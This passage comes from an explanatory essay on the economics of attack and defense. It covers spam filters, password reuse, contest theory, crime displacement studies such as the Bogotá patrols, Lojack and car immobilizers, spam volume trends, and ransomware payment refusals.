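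Removing a spammer in some other way would not have the same effect. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* argues that putting individual spammers out of business achieves little because new ones replace them whenever spamming is profitable. A replacement would earn enough to cover his fixed costs with the 50% filter but not with the 25% filter, so only the 25% filter would keep him out. But according to the article, better filters should raise the return on each delivered message. If so, better filters attract new spammers.

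### Weak targets that nobody attacks

Better protection for some people can also protect their neighbors. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley asked why most internet users come to no harm despite neglecting basic precautions. They cited a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords, along with estimates that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year.

They answer that an attacker who targets people in bulk needs to make money on average, counting all the people on whom the attack fails. For instance, suppose 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of people, and it can find the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack opens one account for every million people tried. If that account holds $100, the attacker has to pay for a million tries to get $100. If 100 attackers use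 the same method, they all get into the same accounts, so each attacker's average return falls to $1 per million people.

Other people's strong passwords therefore protect users with weak ones, as long as there aren't too many weak passwords. Florêncio and Herley imagine that everyone except one user switches to a strong password. That user becomes much safer without doing anything, because guessing passwords is no longer profitable. They conclude that everyone can be careless as long as people are careless in different ways.

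This is compatible with Reshef and Solan's result, because their model allows both outcomes. It also has a deterrence threshold, which depends on the average quality of everyone's filters. Above the threshold, better filters for some people can mean more spam for others, while below it spam stops for everyone. In the example with two spammers, half of the users have no filter, which is enough to make spam profitable even if everyone else is perfectly protected. Spam would stop only if unfiltered users made up less than about 6.4% of the total.

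The free ride also depends on attackers not knowing who is weak. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* works out how hard it is to find the right people when each attack takes individual effort. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs to succeed once in every 20 attacks to make a profit. He must then find a visible trait that is 500 times more common among worthwhile victims than among everyone else. As worthwhile victims become rarer, he needs a more selective test, which also misses more of them. A tenfold drop in their numbers therefore usually cuts his return by more than a factor of ten.

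As protection spreads through a population, it can also reduce attacks on unprotected targets (diffusion of benefits) if attackers can't see who has it, but it can shift attacks onto those targets (displacement) if attackers can. Clarke and Weisburd describe a diffusion of benefits on buses where children couldn't tell which ones had cameras.

AI may make it cheaper for attackers to examine targets individually. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) had language models search half a million emails from the energy company Enron for valuable information. In one comparison, a model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, with fewer false alarms. Searching the whole collection cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest models and $1.50 with the conventional tool, but the researchers expected prices to fall until such searches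 became profitable. People who are safe only because examining them individually costs too much would then lose that protection.

Florêncio and Herley limit their argument to strangers who want money. A jealous former partner, or anyone with a grudge against a particular company, doesn't need the attack to be profitable on average across a million people.

### The fixed cost of a bypass

An attacker can also look for a way around the defense. Finding one may be expensive, but reusing it costs little. Carlini and colleagues model the value of an attack on software as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. They point out that a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Attackers who have to develop their own methods therefore prefer the popular program. For the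 same reason, bypassing a defense that everyone uses is more profitable than bypassing one of many different defenses.

Suppose 100 attackers each earn $1,000 a month until a new defense makes their attacks unprofitable and they all stop. A bypass would cost $20,000 to develop and would restore their old profits for six months, until defenders close the gap. It would be worth only $6,000 to each attacker, so nobody develops it just for their own use. But someone could develop it, sell it to ten attackers for $3,000 each, and make a $10,000 profit. If all 100 eventually buy it, attacks return to their old level. Researchers who stopped measuring before the bypass went on sale would have concluded that the defense eliminated attacks.

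Attacks could even rise above their old level. A packaged bypass may attract people who previously lacked the skill to attack, and buyers who expect it to stop working soon have a reason to hurry. However, if heavy use alerts the defenders, buyers may use it sparingly to make it last.

Whether anyone develops the bypass can depend on how quickly defenders close the gap. If they close it after one month, the bypass is worth up to $1,000 to each attacker and $100,000 to all of them, so developing it can still pay. If they close it after five days, the bypass is worth less than $17,000 in total, so nobody can recover the $20,000 cost of developing it.

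Markets for such tools exist, including a Russian one for attack technology that the security researcher Allodi infiltrated. Sellers there may not want as many customers as possible, because buyers who use the same method on the same victims have to share the proceeds, as in the example of the dog's name. A bypass is most valuable to an attacker who has it to himself, because the filter still blocks his competitors. He keeps his old success rate and has fewer competing messages in victims' inboxes.

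### Sending more or getting better

Whether an attacker compensates with volume or invests in a bypass depends on how much he already spends. If a defense divides his success rate by k, he can restore his old number of successes by sending k times as many messages, which adds k − 1 times his previous spending on messages. A bypass that restores his old success rate is the better choice only if it costs less than that added spending.

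At Simpson's prices, when filters go from catching 90% of spam to catching 99%, a spammer who was sending a million messages has to spend an extra $900 to get the same number through, so he should pay no more than that for a bypass. A spammer who was spending $10,000 would pay up to $90,000. Large attackers are therefore more likely to improve their methods, while small ones are more likely to send more messages unless they can buy a bypass cheaply.

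Stronger defenses also make a bypass more attractive. If the filters catch 99.9%, the smaller spammer needs 100 million messages and would pay up to $9,900 for a bypass that lets him go back to sending one million. The defender would then see attempts fall by 99% while the number of people reached stays the same. Falling attempts can therefore mean that attackers have found a better method.

### When a stronger defender draws more effort

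Economists use contest theory to study rivals whose chances of winning depend on how much effort each makes. In the best-known model, which Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, each side's chance equals its share of the total effort. If the defender has made effort d and the attacker then makes effort a, the attacker wins with probability a/(a + d). For a prize worth G, the attacker's best effort is √(Gd) − d.

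If the prize is worth $1,000 and the defender spends $90, the attacker spends $210 and has a 70% chance of winning. If the defender spends $250, the attacker also spends $250 and has a 50% chance. If the defender spends $810, the attacker spends only $90 and has a 10% chance. If the defender spends $1,000, the attacker gives up. Majumdar and Chavan's model of a race to find flaws produces the same curve, with the attacker's spending rising and then falling as the defender spends more.

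A favored attacker therefore responds to a stronger defense with more effort, and an underdog responds with less. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) found that both responses are possible in a more general model of terrorism. More protection can lead terrorists to put in more effort to make up for their lower chance of doing damage, or less effort because attacking has become less worthwhile.

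A defender who moves first can take this into account. *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) showed that a favorite who can commit in advance chooses more effort than he would if both sides chose at the same time, while an underdog chooses less. This is because a strong defender gains from discouraging the attacker, and a weak one from not provoking him. *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) tested these predictions in an experiment. Favorites who moved first committed extra effort, and underdogs often chose the best response to it, but overall behavior matched the theory only partly.

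Evidence from sports is less favorable to the standard model, which predicts that both sides put in less effort as their abilities become more unequal. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) found that results from darts did not support this prediction. However, darts takes little physical effort, and the finding depends on the assumption that better performance reflected more effort.

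The standard predictions also depend on the formula that converts effort into a chance of winning. In Tullock's model, extra effort by the side that is ahead always makes the other side's effort less effective. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, call this suppression and show that it follows from the formula, whatever numbers go into it. In their own model, the leader's extra effort can instead make the other side's effort more effective, which they call empowerment. One of their examples is a patent race in which the leading firm's discoveries leak to its rival. Under empowerment the predictions reverse, so a defender who is ahead draws more effort from the attacker by pulling further ahead.

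Defenses might have this effect if they teach attackers something useful. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* argues that defenders pay heavily to learn to identify spam, while spammers can find out for free which of their messages the filters divert. It proposes that email providers create many realistic fake accounts, some of which reply to spam. Spammers would waste messages on these accounts and then have to pay to find out which apparent customers were fake.

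## Field experiments and evaluations in crime prevention

In the models, attackers who face a better defense may try more often, move to other targets or give up. Criminologists and economists have studied what real offenders do after a city adds patrols or a government requires a new kind of lock. They have mostly looked at whether crime moved elsewhere, because police records show where crimes happen but seldom how many attempts fail.

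### Doubled patrols in Bogotá

*Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) describes the largest randomized trial, which took place in Bogotá in 2016. The researchers worked with the city and its police to select 1,919 streets, each a stretch of road between two intersections. These made up 1.4% of the city's streets and had 21% of its reported crime. A lottery assigned 756 of them to extra police patrols and 201 to better city services, such as street light repairs and garbage collection. Both counts include 75 streets that were assigned both, and the rest got neither.

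For eight months, officers spent an average of 169 minutes a day on the streets chosen for extra patrols and 92 minutes on the others in the trial. The city didn't hire anyone for this, so officers took about a minute a day from each of the other streets on their beats. City services improved less. Contractors fixed the lights on 41 of the 47 streets that needed it, but they cleaned up only 74 of the 123 that needed cleaning, and residents hardly noticed a difference.

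Over the eight months, the average untreated street in the trial had 0.74 reported crimes. Extra patrols reduced this by about 13% and better services by about 18%, but either reduction could be due to chance. Across all the treated streets, the two measures prevented about 100 crimes in total. Streets that got both had 57% fewer reported crimes. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a crime policy research center's summary of the later journal version, gives 45.6%. But only 75 streets got both, they happened to have more crime to begin with, and the result depends on how the researchers adjusted for that.

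To look for displacement, the researchers compared streets within 250 meters of a treated street with streets farther away. Streets near the extra patrols had an average of 0.017 more crimes each, or about one more for every 60 streets. Across the roughly 52,000 streets that close, that adds up to about 870 crimes. After adding the effects of city services and subtracting the crimes prevented on treated streets, the researchers estimated that reported crime in the city rose by 813, or 2%.

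| Type of reported crime | Estimated change across the city | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | +813 | −583 to +1,720 |
| Property crime | +990 | −167 to +1,769 |
| Violent crime | −177 | −786 to +250 |
| Homicide and sexual assault only | −60 | −159 to +43 |

Every interval in the table includes zero, so the trial doesn't establish that crime rose. A large fall is unlikely, since the researchers ruled out a reduction of more than 2% to 3%. The estimated drop in homicides and sexual assaults is about 5% of the city's total, which would matter a great deal if real. The evidence that property crime and violent crime responded differently is somewhat stronger. If the measures had the same effect on both, a gap this large would appear only about 7% of the time.

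Blattman and colleagues think motive explains the difference. A thief who sees police on one street still wants money and can walk to another street. A fight that doesn't break out in front of a patrol may never happen, and the mayor's office attributed 81% of the city's homicides in 2015 to fights. The patrols also didn't lead to more arrests, so the thieves were free to go elsewhere.

The size of the estimated displacement is a reason to doubt it. The estimates imply that the two measures prevented about 100 crimes on treated streets and added about 900 nearby. A thief who moves to a poorer street might steal more often to make up for it, but is unlikely to steal nine times as often. Either the measures prevented far more crime on the treated streets than estimated, or much of the increase nearby was due to chance.

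### Why small increases are hard to measure

Santiago Tobón, one of the researchers, gave an example of the difficulty in an interview with Méndez Beck in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Suppose a city has 100 hot spots (streets with a lot of crime), each with ten crimes, and extra policing eliminates crime from half of them. The drop on those streets is easy to see. But if the ten crimes from each street spread evenly across 20 neighboring streets, each neighbor gets only half a crime more. A researcher could easily miss that increase and report no displacement, even though all 500 crimes still happened.

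In Bogotá, the city's layout made the problem worse. High-crime streets in the center are so close together that almost any lottery would have put most of them within 250 meters of a treated street. The group of streets near the patrols was therefore mostly central streets, which may differ from others in ways that affect crime. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to streets that had been unlikely to end up in their group. They also reran the lottery thousands of times on a computer to see how often a difference as large as the real one would appear if the patrols had no effect. For all crime near the extra patrols, it appeared in about 11% of the reruns.

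A standard analysis would have produced a much larger estimate of displacement, with far too much certainty. The trial covered thousands of streets, but they weren't independent observations. Streets in the same part of the city tended to fall into the same group, so the trial was closer to a comparison of a few dozen areas. The estimate also depends on how displacement is assumed to work. When the researchers counted how many treated streets each street had nearby, instead of just whether it had any, the sign of the effect reversed and the result became too uncertain to interpret.

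A similar trial in Medellín, Colombia, had different results. Police added 50 to 70 minutes of patrols at 384 hot spots. *Hot spots policing in a high crime environment* reports no displacement and estimates that car thefts fell by about 11% across the city, though the patrols had no direct effect on other crimes.

A large increase in policing can greatly reduce crime in the protected area and have little effect just outside it. After a terrorist attack on the main Jewish center in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government put police outside every Jewish institution in the country around the clock. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found that car theft fell sharply where the police were standing, with no appreciable change farther away. However, Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, pointed out that police had moved from unprotected blocks to protected ones. If this made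 unprotected blocks less safe, comparing them with protected blocks would exaggerate how much the guards reduced theft.

### What the reviews count

Most earlier research was more encouraging than the Bogotá trial. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as locks, lighting and cameras, which make crime harder or riskier without trying to change offenders. They concluded that displacement was the exception and, when it occurred, was usually smaller than the reduction in crime. The evaluations contained 574 checks for displacement or diffusion of benefits, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%.

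CREST's figures are very different, with displacement in 38 of 69 studies (55%) and diffusion in 30 of 33 (91%). One reason is that CREST counted studies, while Guerette and Bowers counted checks. If a study checks six places for displacement and finds it in one, CREST's method counts one study with displacement, while Guerette and Bowers's method counts one positive check and five negative ones. The evaluations that Guerette and Bowers reviewed averaged between five and six checks each. If every check had an independent 26% chance of finding displacement, about 80% of the evaluations would have found it at least once. Positive checks probably cluster in certain evaluations, though, which would lower that share.

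The 91% may also be too high because researchers may have been more likely to check for diffusion when they had already noticed crime falling nearby. Only 33 studies checked for diffusion, compared with 69 for displacement. If all 33 were among the 69 and there was no diffusion in the other 36, the share of the 69 with diffusion would be 43%.

Guerette and Bowers found displacement and diffusion nearly equally often, but the breakdown in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* shows a pattern that the overall result does not.

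| What might have changed | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

Place is the only row with more diffusion than displacement. In the other four rows combined, displacement appears in 28% of checks and diffusion in 17%. The common claim that diffusion is at least as likely as displacement therefore rests on the results for place, the kind of displacement researchers have studied most. The other rows may exaggerate displacement, since researchers may look for a change of method mainly when they already suspect one. But these rows still make it hard to conclude from the totals that offenders rarely adapt.

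Counting positive results also ignores their size. Two later reviews averaged the effects instead. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) combined 16 studies and found a significant drop in crime where the police concentrated their efforts. Crime nearby also tended to fall, but the drop was not statistically significant. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep and colleagues, 2014) identified 43 studies of measures covering areas larger than hot spots and could average the results of 20. Crime fell in the target areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

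Blattman and colleagues argue that such averages are much less certain than they appear. In one review of hot spots policing, eight of the 13 estimates of nearby effects were so precise that chance would produce them less than once in a thousand times. Yet the median study had fewer than 30 treated places, and their own trial in Bogotá, with hundreds of treated streets, was far less precise. They suspect that the earlier studies treated neighboring places as independent when they were not. But their trial doesn't refute the reviews either, because the average diffusion in that review was just inside the range that the Bogotá results allowed.

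These studies are good evidence against the old assumption that all prevented crime moves elsewhere. If it did, the reviews would show large increases in crime near most successful projects. The studies are weaker evidence that a defense also protects nearby places, because an average effect near zero could result from displacement in some places and diffusion of benefits in others.

### Displacement that evaluations miss

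Evaluators usually look for displaced crime close to the treated area, which makes sense because offenders prefer places they know. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls this "familiarity decay." But displacement is harder to detect when crimes move farther away. If 100 thefts move to a neighborhood that normally has 400 a year, the 25% increase will stand out. If they scatter across a city that normally has 10,000, the increase is 1%, about as much as the total varies by chance from one year to the next.

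Other offenders may disappear from the data. They can move to a jurisdiction that doesn't share its records, take up internet fraud, or switch to shoplifting, which shops rarely report. Blattman and colleagues tested for effects up to 500 meters away, so they would have missed a burglar who went across the city instead. They also relied on reported crime, and in their survey of about 24,000 residents, only 27% of the victims had reported the crime. Unreported crimes are missing from the comparison, though reporting probably didn't bias it, because residents of treated streets were no more willing than others to report a crime.

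A change of method is harder still to find, because a record of a burglary may not include how the burglar got in. CREST found spatial displacement in 28 studies but tactical displacement in only three. Two of those three were studies of security upgrades against burglary, such as stronger doors, and in the third, pirates changed their tactics after protection at sea increased. The review's only example of a change of target came from a scheme in which residents marked their belongings, where burglaries of homes fell and burglaries of businesses rose. In another study, vehicle theft, robbery and bicycle theft all increased after households installed security devices against burglary. If evaluators had counted only home burglaries, they would have missed these increases and judged both schemes completely successful.

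### A tracking device that thieves couldn't see

Car theft is easier to study because insurers normally require owners to report it. It also allows an unusual comparison, because a company sold the same device in two countries and thieves in only one of them could tell which cars had it.

Lojack, which went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986, is a radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports the car stolen, the transmitter starts sending a signal that leads the police to it. In the United States, cars with Lojack had no sticker, so thieves couldn't tell which cars had it. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that car theft dropped sharply in central cities where Lojack was available and more modestly in the rest of those states. Other types of crime hardly changed, so thieves do not seem to have switched to them.

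The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the research, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), reports that car theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach after Lojack arrived. Other causes may have contributed to these declines. Ayres and Levitt estimated that Lojack itself prevented one theft a year for every three devices in central cities. Police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had Lojack, compared with about 60% of all stolen cars, and were three times as likely to make an arrest.

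In Mexico, Ford had exclusive rights to Lojack and fitted it free of charge to certain new models in four states. Its dealers advertised this heavily, so thieves knew which models to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) uses insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to compare thefts of each model before and after Lojack arrived, allowing for trends in each state. A comparison with other states would have been misleading because thefts might have moved there.

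The protected cars became 48% less likely to be stolen, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. In states without the program, thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year, so displacement cancelled 18% of the gain. Thefts of other models did not clearly increase, even in the same states. Gonzalez-Navarro thinks this is because many thieves were supplying parts for particular models. They followed the model to another state instead of taking a different car on the same street, so a search of the surrounding neighborhood would have missed the displaced thefts.

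His earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), estimated that thefts of protected cars fell by 55% and concluded that most of the prevented thefts had moved to neighboring states. The later version puts the share that moved at less than a fifth. Both versions report that some thefts moved, but the difference shows how much an estimate of displacement can depend on the analysis.

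### Why hiding a defense can help

The 2008 draft also includes a model that helps explain the contrast between the two countries. In the model, a thief weighs what he can sell a car for against the effort of stealing it and the risk of losing the car and going to jail.

Suppose a car is worth $1,000 to a thief, stealing it takes $500 worth of effort, and an arrest costs him the equivalent of $5,000. One car in ten has a tracker that always leads to his arrest before he can sell the car. If he can see which cars have trackers, he steals one of the others and makes $500. If he can't, he has a 90% chance of earning $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing $5,000. That averages $400, less than the $500 worth of effort, so he steals none of them. Hidden trackers therefore protect all ten owners, while visible ones leave nine exposed, possibly to more thefts than before.

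The effect of a hidden device depends on whether it leads to the thief's arrest or only stops the engine from starting. If it only stops the engine, he wastes his effort on one car in ten and moves on to the next. Stealing is still profitable, so he makes 11% more attempts to steal the same number of cars. A hidden defense that only blocks attacks can therefore lead to volume compensation, whereas one that punishes the attacker makes every further attempt risky.

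Lojack could deter thieves even though only about 1.5% to 2% of cars had it in the American markets that Ayres and Levitt studied, because the risk of getting caught grows with the number of cars a thief steals. If 2% of cars have a tracker, a thief who steals 50 has a 64% chance of taking at least one that does. The risk also grows with each car for "chop shops," where mechanics take stolen cars apart for resale, since a single tracker can lead the police to the whole operation. In Los Angeles, Lojack helped the police break up 53 chop shops.

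But people have little reason to buy a hidden defense. Ayres and Levitt calculated that Lojack owners received less than 10% of its total benefit, while nearly all the rest went to other people whose cars thieves no longer stole. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more device was as much as 15 times its cost. Visible protection, however, attracts buyers partly because it sends thieves to somebody else, so people may spend more on it than it is worth to society.

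### Protection on every new car

A government can limit displacement by requiring protection on all targets of a certain kind. From October 1998, every new passenger car sold in the European Union had to have an electronic immobilizer, which keeps the engine from running without the right key. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) studied the effect on car theft in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. The share of new Dutch cars with an immobilizer rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998, so the study could compare cars built shortly before and after the change.

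An earlier draft of *The engine immobiliser* (2016) found that immobilizers cut the overall rate of car theft by about half, even after subtracting the thefts that moved to unprotected cars. It found no sign that thieves had switched to related crimes such as stealing motorcycles. The published version revised the reduction in car theft to 40% and estimated that preventing one theft required immobilizers in 34 cars, which at €50 each cost €1,700.

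Thefts did move to older cars, and van Ours and Vollaard describe this displacement as substantial during the first ten years. A thief can't see an immobilizer from the street, but he can see that a car is new and tell roughly when it was built from its Dutch license plate, so immobilizers are more like the advertised Lojacks in Mexico than the secret ones in the United States. But this kind of displacement shrinks as owners scrap their old cars. Thieves who wanted fairly new cars to sell would have run out of unprotected ones within a few years, while joyriders could go on finding unprotected older cars for much longer. Britain's steering locks also pushed thieves toward older cars at first and seem to have worked better over a longer period.

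Thieves also changed their methods. At first, the immobilizer itself was almost impossible to defeat, so they stole keys from restaurants, changing rooms and homes, or hauled cars away on flatbed trucks. These methods were slow and risky. About ten years after the device was introduced, some thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. This took preparation and technical knowledge that occasional thieves didn't have, so the immobilizer still stopped many of them.

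Since 1999, the Netherlands has similarly required burglary-proof doors and windows in all new homes. In *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, van Ours and Vollaard estimated that the rule reduced the annual burglary rate in new homes from 1.1% to 0.8%. Burglars also seemed to avoid older, less protected homes next to the new ones, which suggests diffusion. The overall effect on older homes was unclear, so the rule may also have pushed some burglars toward homes farther away.

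### Who moves and who gives up

People are most likely to switch targets or methods when they want something specific and have another way to get it. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found an example in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), which analyzed quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. After airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but assassinations, kidnappings and other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Terrorists who wanted hostages to bargain with could take them outside an airport. Many hijackers released their passengers, whereas assassins set out to kill, so deaths could have risen even if the total number of attacks fell.

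Blattman and colleagues cite two less extreme cases. When the Mexican authorities cracked down on drug trafficking in some municipalities, the traffickers had a business to protect and moved it to others nearby. When police in India set up checkpoints for drunk drivers, the drivers still had to get home, so they took other routes.

Offenders with weaker motives often quit when a crime becomes harder to commit. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, many of the women working in a London street prostitution market gave it up after the authorities closed streets and increased policing. They had done it because it was an easy way to make money, and these measures made it harder. Check fraud in Sweden dropped after new identification rules, with no sign that the fraudsters had turned to other crimes. In the early 1990s, better security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles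 reduced robberies at the machines without any apparent increase in bank or other robberies.

These examples suggest that the average in a review depends heavily on which offenders its studies cover. A finding that displacement is uncommon among vandals and opportunistic thieves does not reliably predict what professional thieves or terrorists will do. But even determined offenders need time to find new places or learn new methods, and they commit fewer crimes in the meantime.

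### Attempts that leave no record

Crime records mostly cover successful attacks. Police may record a burglary attempt if the burglar breaks a window, but a thief who tries 20 car doors and finds them all locked usually leaves no trace. In the terms used earlier, researchers can observe N × s, the number of successes, but rarely N, the number of attempts.

This makes it hard to test for volume compensation. Suppose thefts of cars with immobilizers fall by half. Thieves may be making as many attempts as before and succeeding half as often, or making twice as many attempts and succeeding a quarter as often. The theft figures would be identical, but in the second case twice as many owners would find a damaged lock or a broken window. The immobilizer studies are therefore good evidence that successful thefts fell, but they don't show whether the number of attempts changed.

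Lojack in the United States is an exception. It doesn't stop a thief from driving away, so when it reduces thefts, people must be making fewer attempts. Attempts fell because Lojack raised the expected cost of each one, which is also what reduces attempts in the models of a single attacker.

Decoy computers, called honeypots, let researchers watch attackers more closely. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), David Maimon and colleagues ran two randomized experiments in which some honeypots showed a warning banner to anyone who broke in and the others showed nothing. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 break-ins, and the second used 502 and recorded 3,768.

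The banner didn't make intruders leave immediately or make break-ins less frequent, but intruders who saw it stayed for less time. It therefore probably reduced the harm from each break-in, if an intruder who leaves sooner does less damage. The banner did less to shorten repeated visits on computers with high bandwidth, which may be more useful to an intruder.

An intruder who left early may have gone to another computer, where the researchers couldn't observe him. The banner also appeared only after he had gotten in, so it couldn't lower the chance that a break-in would succeed, as a better password would. To find out whether a lower chance of success leads intruders to try more often, researchers would have to vary the difficulty of getting in and count failed attempts.

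## Attack counts after defenses improved: spam, ransomware and DDoS-for-hire

Spam is easier to study than burglary because failed attempts leave a record. An email provider usually has to receive a message before its filter can reject it, so providers know roughly how much spam arrives as well as how much gets through. The amount arriving rose enormously while filters were spreading.

### Spam's share of email

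The security company Barracuda Networks estimated that spam grew from 5% of email in 2001 to 90–95% in 2007, according to Government Technology's *Nearly 95 Percent of E-mail is Spam, Says Report*. Other estimates are somewhat lower. Heckerman, who began working on spam filters at Microsoft in 1997, estimated with fellow researchers that spam made up about 10% of email in 1998 and as much as 80% around 2007. EmailCloud's short history of spam, *2009*, gives 65% for 2004 and a peak of about 85% in 2009.

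Spam grew far more than its share of email did. By Barracuda's estimate, there were about five spam messages for every 100 legitimate ones in 2001. A 90% share means 900 spam messages for every 100 legitimate ones, and a 95% share means 1,900. Spam therefore grew by a factor of 170 to 360 relative to legitimate email, which was also growing.

Simpson put the accuracy of spam filters at about 90% by 2005. If spammers only wanted to reach as many people as before, a filter that catches 90% of spam would lead them to send ten times as much. The actual increase was at least 17 times as large as that. Even if every filter had caught 99%, spammers would have had to send only 100 times as much to reach the same number of people, which is still less than the actual increase.

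Inboxes probably got worse despite the filters. A filter would have had to catch at least 99.4% of spam in 2007 to keep them as clean as in 2001. Pew Research Center's *Spam 2007* (2007) found that more Americans than ever said their spam had increased, but that it bothered them less than before. It also found that 71% of email users had a filter from their provider or employer.

### Better filters or cheaper sending

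The timing also makes compensation an unlikely main cause. Postini, which sold email filtering to businesses, recorded a 222% increase in spam between November 2005 and March 2007, according to ClickZ's *The Deadly Duo* (2007). Filters would have had to go from catching 90% of spam to catching 97% for compensation to triple the volume. But they were hardly improving by then. Simpson complained in 2008 that for three years a half-percent improvement had counted as a great result at the field's main conference.

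But sending spam was getting much cheaper. Specialists infected other people's computers and rented them to spammers, in one case for $3 a month each, according to Heckerman. In InformationWeek's *Spam Made Up 94% Of All E-Mail In December*, a Postini executive said that attackers could now use more than a million computers. Because the bandwidth was stolen, larger messages cost them nothing extra. In *1 billion messages not served*, Swidler (2007) attributed much of that year's record spam volume to growth in the number of hijacked computers.

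Swidler worked for Postini, which sold spam filters and so had a reason not to blame them. But Princeton CITP, a university research center that sold no filters, gave the same explanation. It added that spammers were probably earning less per message, since they had to move from selling bogus medical products to promoting penny stocks. If sending costs had stayed the same, lower earnings should have led them to send less.

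The two explanations partly overlap, because defenses helped push spammers toward hijacked computers. Until about 2003, most spam came from ordinary commercial servers. In Simpson's account, a new American law against deceptive bulk email then drove spammers underground, and service interruptions led them to start moving to botnets in early 2004. By the end of that year, botnets sent most spam. If he is right, anti-spam measures did increase the volume of spam, but not through volume compensation. Spammers changed their method to avoid being shut down, and the new method turned out to be cheaper, though they might have discovered it anyway.

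Spammers responded to filters. Heckerman and his colleagues tracked the disguises in spam sent to Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. In 2003, 5% of the spam used an easily detected disguise, and once filters began detecting it, its share fell to zero within a year. Over the same period, the share using a harder-to-detect disguise rose from 7% to 15%. Some new filtering techniques worked well on old spam but lost their advantage within a week of deployment. The filtering company MessageLabs stopped more than 21 million different kinds of spam campaign in 2009, over twice as many as in 2008, according to Campus Technology's *Spam and Botnets Litter E-Mail Usage* (2009).

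The clearest sign that a defense affected the volume of spam involves blocklists, shared lists of addresses known to send spam. Most lists were updated hourly, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before the next update. The defense led them to send faster, but they may not have sent more in total.

Even if filters caused some of the growth in spam, they could still have been worth having. Rao and Reiley note that their estimate of what spam costs Americans would be much higher if firms had not invested in anti-spam technology.

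### The McColo shutdown

In November 2008, McColo, a hosting company whose network was a large source of the world's spam, lost its connection to the internet. According to Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year in spam, the volume reaching the businesses that Google protected fell by 70%. By January 26, 2009, it had risen 156% from its low point, to about 77% of its level before the shutdown. Google expected it to return to its old level within a few more months.

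When McColo went offline that November, spammers lost sending capacity and volume fell immediately, with no sudden change in filters. This suggests that capacity had been limiting how much they sent, as it would for spammers who always send as much as they can. Spammers aiming for a fixed income could have had spare capacity to draw on. The recovery doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of spammer, because both would want to rebuild.

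The shutdown prevented a lot of spam for a few months, but it barely shows up in the annual figures. An unprotected user would have received about 45,000 spam messages in 2008, up 25% from 36,000 in 2007.

### Spam's later decline

Spam's share of email came back down after 2009. This counts against the strong version of the compensation argument, that spammers always send more when filters improve. If that were true and filters kept improving, spam's share should have kept rising.

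A weaker version of the claim is still possible. Spam could have followed the curve in the single-attacker models, where attempts rise and then fall as a defense improves. But a theory that allows for both a rise and a fall can fit almost any history unless someone works out in advance where the peak should be. The location of the peak depends on the price of sending spam, which changed over the years.

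Spam's share of email can also fall because legitimate email grows. Suppose there are 85 spam messages and 15 legitimate ones. If legitimate email grows to 85 messages while spam stays the same, spam's share falls from 85% to 50%. Spammers may also have moved to text messages or social networks, and a count of emails would miss that displacement.

### Ransomware victims who refuse to pay

Ransomware gangs break into an organization's computers, lock its files, steal its data or both, and then demand money. A victim with a backup can restore its files and refuse to pay. Refusing acts as a partial defense for victims as a group because it makes each attack less likely to earn money. But if gangs respond by attacking more often, more organizations are harmed, including those that refuse to pay.

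In 2025, ransomware attacks and victims' refusals to pay both seemed to rise. Most of the figures come from *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, a report by Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* lists the share of victims who paid each year.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims claimed by gangs, with 2024 as 100 | 100 | 150 |
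| Share of victims who paid | 63.8% | 28.8% |
| Total payments | $892 million | $820 million |
| Median payment | $12,738 | $59,556 |

The share who paid had been 78.9% in 2022 and 72.2% in 2023, so the drop in 2025 was far larger than in earlier years. (Chainalysis itself rounds the 2025 figure to 28%.)

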